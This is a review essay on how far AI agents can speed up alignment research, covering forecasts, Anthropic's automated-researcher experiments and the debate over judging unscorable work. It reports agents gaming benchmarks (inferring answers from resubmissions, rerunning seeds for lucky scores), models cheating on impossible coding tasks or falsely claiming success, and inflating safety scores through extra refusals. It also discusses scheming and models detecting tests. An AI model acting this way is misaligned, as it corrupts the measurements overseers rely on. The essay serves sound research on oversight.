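| *Scalable oversight* | 3.88 | 4.76 | 5.12 |
| *Alignment theory* | 1.38 | 4.04 | 5.13 |
| **Average of safety areas (in italics)** | 3.43 | 5.21 | 5.94 |
| **Average of capability areas** | 7.50 | 6.45 | 6.02 |

Wehner predicts from these totals that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. The exception is work on the main training run, where a shortage of computing power limits progress.

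### What the forecast rests on

The last column leaves out feedback and divides by the remaining weights. This is again arithmetic on Wehner's subjective scores, not part of his forecast. Without feedback, the gap between the averages shrinks from 1.24 to about 0.1. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities rise to second place and control to third. So nearly all of capabilities' predicted lead depends on how well researchers can check their work.

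The forecast also depends on the assumption that safety research needs little computing power. This assumption narrows the gap almost as much as the previous factor widens it, and without it the gap would grow to 3.2. Safety teams may run short of computing power sooner than the scores imply, because agents need it too, and safety work received only about 6% of the computing power for AI research in Anthropic's sample week. If so, the forecast is too optimistic about safety research.

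Wehner warns that his results are sensitive to the weights. The two decimal places come from averaging rough judgements, so a difference like the one between control and interpretability means very little. The feedback scores deserve some credit, at least for interpretability, because outside evidence supports them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) scored an agent against explanations in published papers, then found that some of those explanations were doubtful. One paper had described a component as attending to the previous word, but they found that this word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. If experts' published answers are this unreliable, a low score for feedback in interpretability seems fair.

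Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, made the best objection in the comments. He thought the forecast underestimated how long the tasks in capability research will become. Capability researchers need to test whether a change has made a model better. Once models do well at tasks that take a week, the obvious test takes a very long time, so researchers must either speed it up or rely on a quicker measurement that may mislead them. Alignment researchers have never been able to use their obvious test, which would be to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it does, so they have always had to use substitutes, many of which are quick to run.

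Wehner was happy to defer to Shah, who he said had more insight into this, but asked why capability tasks should be longer and whether this held for every area. Shah then narrowed the claim, saying that it doesn't apply to efficiency, where the model's abilities stay the same, and that the main training run already has a good quick measure in how well the model predicts text. He also decided that his point was about feedback, not task length.

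That makes it more important, because feedback has two and a half times the weight. Suppose Shah is right and the feedback scores for scaffolding, post-training and training data should each be 3 points lower (an invented number). Capabilities' lead would fall from 1.24 to 0.72, and it might shrink further as models take on longer tasks.

Shah also thought the forecast should separate a scenario where AI systems scheme from one where they don't, since they may well not scheme at all. Wehner agreed that a more sophisticated model would do this, but said that removing the scheming factor wouldn't change his conclusion. He's right, because the gap would still be 0.94. Another commenter pointed out that capability research may need more taste and creativity than the scores assume if progress comes from new ideas comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Wehner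 conceded that his forecast would then be much less relevant.

Another comment was that mediocre work is more useful in some kinds of research than in others. A pile of mediocre ideas for the main training run is nearly useless, but a large collection of examples in which an AI tries to sabotage code can help people who study control, even if most of the sabotage would fool only an amateur. Wehner liked this point and thought it would favour control, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and work on training data, but he hasn't added it to the scores.

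### Good candidates, and better tests

On present evidence, the kinds of safety research AI can speed up most are building evaluations, red-teaming, and the parts of control that consist of trying many variations. Much of the routine work in interpretability comes next. Scalable oversight and alignment theory come last, along with the conceptual parts of every other area. Hobbhahn and Wehner largely agree on this order, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Wehner drew on both Hobbhahn and Carlsmith when he chose his factors. The order reflects only how much AI can speed up each area, so an area near the bottom may still matter most.

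Evaluations rank high, even though they have the second-lowest feedback score of all ten areas, because the tasks are short and need more engineering than insight. An agent can produce hundreds of new evaluations and easily confirm that they run. It is much harder to determine whether a good result means that the model is safe, and someone still has to do that. A funder who judges a tool by the number of evaluations it produces will therefore overestimate its value.

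Making a problem checkable may therefore be worth more than automating the work on it. If feedback in control were as good as in the average capability area, control's total would rise from 5.78 to 6.69, ahead of post-training. The same improvement in task length would add less than half as much.

Suppose the researcher with the monitors builds a set of test runs in which she knows exactly when the AI misbehaved. A script can then score any monitor, so she can reasonably replace some of her thinking with testing forty versions. If that raises the elasticity in Kwa's formula from 0 to 1, her uplift goes from 1.6 to 2.5 with the same coding tool, far more than the 6% she would gain from coding ten times faster still. Nobody has measured how much a test like this changes the elasticity, so the example shows only how large the effect could be.

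Wehner similarly recommends that researchers build more model organisms, simulated environments for testing control, and experiments that compare scalable oversight methods. Africa thinks new ways of checking claims about alignment would do the most to speed up forming precise questions and choosing between research directions.

A good test takes a lot of upkeep. Hobbhahn expects researchers will one day have to choose among thousands of AI-generated proposals with little time to understand each, and that some models will try to game the test. He therefore wants people whose job is to look for new ways of cheating. A commenter suggested treating a test like published software, with numbered versions, a private portion, and rewards for anyone who can raise the score without improving anything real.

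For some problems, nobody knows how to build the test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers only failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research that can't be measured this way will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. In alignment theory, which has the lowest feedback score by far, a tool builder would first have to find out what a correct answer looks like.

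## What have automated alignment researchers achieved?

AI agents have already outperformed human researchers on alignment problems with a reliable score, at least under the terms of two experiments Anthropic published in 2026, but they have done badly on open research questions.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment, from April, concerns weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become much more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgements that are worse than the systems' own. Nobody can test this directly yet, so researchers use a small, weak model in place of the humans and train a stronger model on its answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a stronger one with 4 billion. The stronger model had to pick the better of two chatbot responses.

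They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 65% right has recovered 5 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

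Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then started nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, each with its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents chose their own experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and shared code. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they had reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the invented example, the humans' student would get 64.6% of the answers right and the agents' student 79.4%.

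One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the strong model's internal activity, without using any labels, for a pattern that separates better responses from worse ones. It gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher, and favoured students whose preference stayed the same when the two responses swapped order. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, and understood them in far less time than inventing them would have taken.

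The comparison with humans makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. The two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and so keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions. Results on fresh data are therefore more informative than the 0.97.

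### Fresh data and a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics and checking code, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

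The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as a method that had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, not the winning method, which scored 0.97, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic both describe it as the best one. The tested method works out which of the teacher's labels are probably wrong by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences. Sonnet's measured preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have helped. The trial shows that a method can score well on small models and help very little elsewhere, but it doesn't settle whether the 0.97 method would work in production.

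The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some inferred correct answers from how the score changed when they resubmitted, and others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and whenever they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. A cap on submissions helped only when it was extremely tight, at around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

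### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (also published as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The experiment covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document a model reads).

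For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would read the literature, write a short paper describing its proposed training method, and then train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It wrote the paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitor read the code before each run and rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used benchmark data.

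A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, a measure much like PGR. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, to reward methods that helped on every benchmark. If a method closed 60%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average would be 43% but its geometric mean only 33%. If it closed none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score would be zero.

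The experiment was also harder to game than the one in April. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and they never saw the test questions or an additional hidden benchmark. The monitors still flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, the agents reran an old method hoping to score higher by chance, and none of the flagged methods became a reported result.

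Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Those larger models were still small, with at most 33 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the response. Models trained with the new methods did better than the untrained model on almost every type of failure. These audits are probably better evidence than the hidden benchmarks, some of which closely resembled the visible ones. For example, the hidden test for power seeking used more games from the same collection as the visible test.

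The evidence that the models kept their other abilities is weaker. Every method had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, but the tests were so short that a method usually failed only if its score dropped by more than 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities. This is too generous, because the tests ruled out a collapse but could easily have missed substantial harm.

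In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Fixing this model is a much more realistic test than fixing a small open one. But Sonnet optimised directly for the audit that produced these numbers, while Anthropic's training has to cover many problems that the audit doesn't measure.

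### Why the comparison with 28 researchers is not a fair race

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people by collecting 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

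Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw how their ideas performed and so couldn't improve them. This matters a lot under a geometric mean, where failing to improve a single benchmark can make the whole score zero. A researcher who chose too low a learning rate might score zero this way, while an agent would notice and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability tests.

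The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy attempts. In an invented example, if all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value on average. The hidden benchmark and the audits confirm that the improvement is real, but they don't remove the advantage of picking the highest score from the comparison.

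In Anthropic's published figures for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 20% is an average over all the human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Both had the same core idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The agents' advantage seems to have come less from having better ideas than from being able to test and adjust them.

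That's still valuable because the agents cost so little. Each agent uses roughly $4 of Claude an hour, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting GPUs. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, and a single idea from them cost up to $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods.

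### What the experiments suggest about building such a tool

Several benchmarks are much better than one, because gains on a single benchmark may not carry over to others. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, with each team working towards a different benchmark. All three teams substantially improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but the average change on tests they hadn't seen was close to zero.

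In some fields, improvements found by automated researchers do transfer to new tasks. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a system that used one benchmark to improve the software around a web-search agent, raising the agent's accuracy on that benchmark from 45% to 68%. The same software also raised accuracy on two unseen benchmarks, by 6 and 8 points, although the 8-point gain had wide error margins. Better search software may be useful for more tasks than a new way of training a small model to refuse, but a tool builder has to test for transfer in both cases.

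Even with several benchmarks, the top of the leaderboard may not mean much. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for each of two failures. The scores below are Petri ratings, on which lower is safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

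Almost all the improvement came in the first half of the search. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they had only four methods per failure. If the pattern holds, a team could stop the search earlier and put the resources it saves into better tests, while losing very little improvement.

Giving the agents a researcher's idea at the start made no measurable difference. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups first read the same literature, which already contained human ideas, so the result shows only that adding one more at the start helps little. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also tried teams of five agents in which each agent was given a different human idea. The agents soon converged on one family of methods anyway, and these teams did no better than unguided ones.

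In April, by contrast, nine agents given different vague directions had done much better than nine given none, although even the undirected agents reached almost three times the human baseline. The later jailbreak result is more reliable because that test ran each kind of team seven times, while the April comparison ran each once. But the two tests used different problems and models, and the later agents started with a literature survey. Giving agents varied starting points takes almost no extra work, so it's worth testing on each new problem.

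Wen and colleagues also found that a fixed workflow (propose, plan, write code, run, analyse) worked worse than letting agents decide the order themselves. Agents given that freedom would run a quick experiment to check an assumption before starting a full training run. This evidence comes from development runs, not a controlled test, but it is a reason not to spend a tool's budget on elaborate instructions.

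Shared knowledge looks more useful. In the August experiment, agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap with their shared forum and 17.1% without it. For agents without internet access, a literature survey raised the result from 20.7% to 29.4%. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these gains. Memory of earlier projects also has mixed effects. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents on nine families of machine-learning tasks and found that keeping code and notes from earlier tasks helped them find better solutions sooner, on average. Under stricter comparisons, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 still benefited substantially from this memory. An agent can lose its early advantage by sticking with an old idea or submitting the wrong solution.

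A tool can also restrict agents too much. Agents working on sycophancy closed at most 4.5% of the gap when they could choose any training data but had to use ordinary supervised training. They closed 18.7% when they could also use one further training technique, and 26.4% with no such restrictions. Each setup was again run once, on a single failure. The results suggest that a tool that only generates training data, perhaps the easiest kind to build, could miss most of the gain.

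### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind most of the August experiment, on a very different task. Agents tried to answer the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of AI credits and access to GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

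The question directly relevant to alignment is whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other is how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. This impressed the reviewers, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ones. But the reviewers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to read.

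The logs show how the projects went wrong. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and never went back to them. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their AI credits unspent, even though their AI reviewers still recommended rejection.

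Anthropic had to guard against cheating, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts at it. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative results. Without a score to raise, they were honest but failed to identify what would make the work good enough.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. A software fault also reset one agent 14 times and the other five times. To check whether the set-up had caused the result, the team ran the second question again with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The new agent found a realistic dataset, whereas the first had mostly worked without one,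 but it used its whole budget in about two days and again produced no new contribution.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's. Both sets of agents could run experiments competently. Anthropic's agents could also use a score to see which experiments had worked and when an idea deserved more effort. The agents in the other study had to judge this for themselves, and they did it badly. Newer models may do better, but a funder shouldn't expect an agent that excels with a score to manage without one.

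### The scarce input becomes the score

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. That seems right for problems like theirs. Once there is a way to score results, another 150 attempts cost relatively little, but if the scoring is wrong, those attempts produce a method that exploits the mistake.

In a larger run in the August experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse significantly more harmless ones. The best method that passed this check scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0 but failed. Without the check, the agents would have reported more than twice as much progress and delivered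 a less helpful model.

Building such a score takes human work. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses by hand. They also required the untrained model to score between 5% and 90%, so that it had room to improve and its low scores didn't merely reflect a lack of ability. Some benchmarks will become too easy as models improve, so somebody has to keep replacing them.

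Funders should therefore pay for better tests. Another team can start from the code Anthropic has published for both of its systems, but it will more often lack a varied set of tests for the failure it cares about, including at least one that the agents never see, and a check for the obvious ways of cheating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* proposes a tool that would do part of this job by turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that the model is unlikely to recognise as one.

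The study by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't show whether AI reviewers can recognise good open-ended research. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, which agrees with the experts, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Someone would have to test such reviewers on good papers too. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually let people train agents to judge this vaguer kind of work, but the methods would have to transfer far more reliably than they did in April.

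Some failures will remain slow to measure even with a good test. The August agents could make so many attempts because each training run took half an hour. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on a task for two days, the five agents would complete five attempts in 48 hours instead of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore also want tools that predict which experiments will succeed, and quick measurements that reliably indicate how a long run will end.

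## Can tools help with research whose results are hard to check?

When a research question has no score, people have to judge the answer, and their judgment may be worst where safety depends on it most. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute published *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which argues that automated research could therefore convince a company that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

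### From research results to a safety decision

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company whose AI agents help it align the next generation of agents, which then help with the generation after that. Before the company puts a new generation to work, it needs an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are scheming. The estimate has to be low and calibrated, so that if many such assessments put the risk at 1%, about 1% of those agents are scheming.

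This assessment depends on two difficult judgements. Nobody can directly measure what a very capable AI would do if it had the chance to cause a disaster, so researchers measure proxies, such as how honestly it answers test questions. The first judgement is how much these proxies reveal about the AI's behaviour in the situations that matter. The second is how to combine the results of many studies, whose errors may have a common cause.

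Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks. Their evidence is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", and the field abandoned this idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake, but psychology has corrected itself less well because its hypotheses are harder to test. This history shows that whole fields can be wrong for a long time, but not how often alignment researchers misjudge a proxy.

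### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to find

People make such mistakes without AI too, so the argument also depends on automation making them harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think it does.

Companies train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose reviewers always object to a missing comparison group but rarely notice when a script cuts off long transcripts. An agent trained on their ratings will always include a comparison group but may still cut off transcripts. Its work will contain fewer errors, but reviewers will miss almost all of those that remain.

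Agents also make mistakes that human researchers are unlikely to make, so a reviewer may not look for them. For example, an agent might save an experiment as "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read the file name and detect that it's being tested.

A thousand copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they're likely to share blind spots. If the model gives too much weight to what other models write about their own reasoning, every copy will. Human researchers also share biases, but they have at least learned from different teachers.

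Agents produce a lot of research, which makes shared flaws harder to spot. Ten studies form 45 pairs that might have a flaw in common, while a thousand studies form 499,500. Reviewers under pressure to keep up will also check each study less carefully.

Finally, a good solution might rest on arguments that people can't follow. An agent that has seen millions of training runs might learn to recognise the safe ones by patterns that humans have no concepts for. If it were wrong, nobody could find the mistake in its reasoning.

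Today's models make errors on hard tasks. When their developers tested them on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, and the experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues easily found what was wrong with the agents' papers. The claim that AI's errors will be harder to catch than people's is therefore still a prediction. The point about shared weights is the most secure of the five, because it follows from how companies run many copies of a model.

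### When five studies are worth one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a dangerous fault and five studies test for it, each with a 20% chance of missing it. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all five miss the fault is 0.2^5 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. But if they share a flaw, such as a test environment that the model can recognise as a test, and this means that whenever one study misses the fault they all do, the chance is 0.2, so five reassuring results provide no more evidence than one.

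In practice, people don't know whether the studies share a flaw. If there is a 10% chance that they do, the chance that all five miss the fault is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.00032 = 0.0203, which is 63 times as high as for independent studies. The table shows what more research would add:

| Studies | Chance that all of them miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 5, certainly independent | 0.0003 |
| 5, certainly sharing one flaw | 0.2 |
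| 5, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | 0.0203 |
| 50, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | 0.0200 |
| 5, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw, plus 1 that can't share it | 0.0041 |

Adding 45 more studies of the same kind barely reduces the risk, while adding one that would fail for different reasons reduces it by 80%. A tool that produces many similar studies would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

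Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find no scheming but assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers stop being good evidence. The links between studies can also change suddenly. If a new generation of agents learned to manipulate its own training, the conclusions of every study that had ruled this out would become invalid at once. The company could keep the links simple by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent picks the papers, the company has to trust the agent's choice.

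### Claims that are unsafe to test

Other fields can find such flaws by trying things out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK institute's alignment team, explains that alignment researchers often can't, because more direct tests are usually both more informative and more dangerous. For example, the most direct test of a new drug is to give it to patients, but the patients may die. A test in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a person.

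Developers who want an AI that makes money can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones. They can let it trade with pretend money, then real money, and eventually let it try to raise the value of a company. A failure may be expensive, but the developers can learn from it and try again. The note claims only that this feedback is fairly safe to collect, and the resulting AI may still be dangerous. The direct test of alignment, which Shah also ruled out, is to give an AI enough power to take over, and nobody could correct a failure. The safe alternative is to ask whether the alignment research looks good to human reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues distrust that judgement.

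Many alignment claims can be checked directly. For example, researchers can safely test whether a training method makes today's models flatter people less. Claims about what a much more capable system would do with real power are harder to check. Whether useful tests exist between these extremes depends on how much researchers can learn about later models from today's, and on whether AI improves gradually. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can test their predictions about the next one while mistakes are still recoverable.

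### The buyer who can't judge

John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, had raised a related objection. He compares people who want AI to solve alignment to the client in a comic video who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert in the video at least tries to explain the problem, but a worse one would deliver something that looked right, and the client wouldn't know it was wrong. The client couldn't then find and fix the failures, as people usually do, because they wouldn't recognise them.

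Wentworth describes someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, because it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss trusts the answer, although it has nothing to do with whether the plan would work. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

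His objection also applies to tools. A better interface can prevent mistakes only if its designer already knows which ones users are likely to make. He therefore advises people who hope to hand alignment to AI to learn more about its hardest parts themselves, and thinks even partial knowledge helps. A funder could act on this by paying experienced alignment researchers to help design a tool, not just to test it at the end.

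A later reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that checking an idea is easier than coming up with one. If this were mostly false, even a person who had solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. That's a strong reply to the claim that outsourcing can't work at all, but it's weaker when an argument leaves something out. Researchers can usually see that a missing consideration matters once somebody points it out, but it's much harder to confirm that nothing is missing. The reviewer also conceded that a reckless company might ask its AI for advice and then follow a reckless plan.

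Wentworth mainly blames the buyer's ignorance, which training can reduce. The UK argument is that experts' judgement is flawed too, which is a more pessimistic view.

### Start with the research people can check

Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is hard to judge, and proposes automating experimental research first. AI agents could then run a huge number of experiments on ways of judging other research. Some would test methods that help people evaluate a piece of work, such as splitting it into parts or having two AIs debate it. Others would study whether the AI that produced the work was honestly trying to get it right, as we often have good reason to think a human colleague was. Interpretability might provide evidence of this, as might experiments on how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

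He also sets a lower target than superintelligence. People would only need to judge research at the level of the best human experts, and AI of that quality could help with what comes later.

Carlsmith accepts that someone has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, and that this is partly conceptual work. He disagrees with the UK authors about whether people can do enough of this work themselves with help from experiments. He cautiously expects that they can.

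Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the better methods of judging will arrive. If a company trains agents to predict the results of honesty tests in the hope that they'll become good at designing new ones, the training can be no better than the original tests. Splitting a hard question into parts still leaves some that need judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately flawed model apply to the next generation of agents. A debate works through the steps of a deductive argument, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. These problems may be solvable, and Carlsmith's automated experimenters could work on them.

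Jan Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic still. In *Alignment is not solved*, he points out that the company's models behaved better and better in automated audits over six months of 2025. Simple changes to training reduced one kind of misbehaviour, in which models acted against the people they worked for, to essentially zero. He calls the audits very imperfect, and they cover models whose work people can still read.

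Like Carlsmith, Leike thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He thinks they could judge its work, because alignment research is their own field. He also thinks much of the field is already measurable. Models that lack good research judgement could try many things, and people could ask them to replicate the most interesting results many times. But he admits that his team spent much of 2025 working on hard tasks that lack clear criteria and made little progress.

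Pfau, one of the UK authors, replied in a comment on the post that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field that relies on one model loses this protection. He argued that people cannot simply check the difficult judgements separately, because an agent makes dozens of them whenever it writes code, including what to plot and which patterns to mention. He also expects these judgements to get worse as models surpass human abilities, because the models will have less human work to learn from.

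Leike answered that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time, and can correct shared errors when they find them. He thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much. So the two disagree mainly about how many errors human review will catch. Pfau's argument about replication is better, since repeated runs of the same model average out random errors but not shared ones, as in the table above. Leike's plan would be much stronger if a different model, or a person, did the replicating.

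Leike also says that his team spends only a very small part of its time on decisions about research taste. That small share matters for speed but not much for safety, because a ten-minute decision about what a test measures can make a month of experiments worthless.

### Tools that look for mistakes

If the UK paper is right, a tool that produces more hard-to-check research may do harm, because it adds volume and confidence without much independent evidence. If Leike is right, people will have to review far more research than they do today. Either way, people need tools that find errors, criticise arguments and repeat experiments.

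Such a tool doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, because human review isn't very good. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended accepting the paper. It suggests that language models should point reviewers to places likely to contain errors, since an overall score for a paper doesn't show where the errors are.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker in which one copy of GPT-5 looks for mistakes and another tries to remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 published machine-learning papers, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Human experts examined 316 of these and confirmed 263, or 83%. To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. Most of the mistakes in published papers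 were minor, but the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they were published.

Google has reported better results with a more elaborate tool. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into sections, uses more computing on the difficult ones, then combines the reports and removes claims that a web search contradicts. In a test on 26 papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, the tool found 26 of the errors, while a single request to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16.

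This is good evidence that building a tool can improve on the model alone, although some of the gain must come from the extra computing. But the sample is small, and Google was testing its own product. The errors had also led to public corrections or retractions, so an outside test should check that the model hadn't already read about them.

Google also offered earlier versions of the tool to authors at two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). Among those who answered a survey, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said it had found a significant gap in their theory, one that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, 31% ran new experiments because of its comments. More than 90% at both conferences found it helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. It sometimes claimed that a correct proof was false. Authors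 know their own proofs well enough to dismiss a bad objection quickly, but an outside reviewer may need hours.

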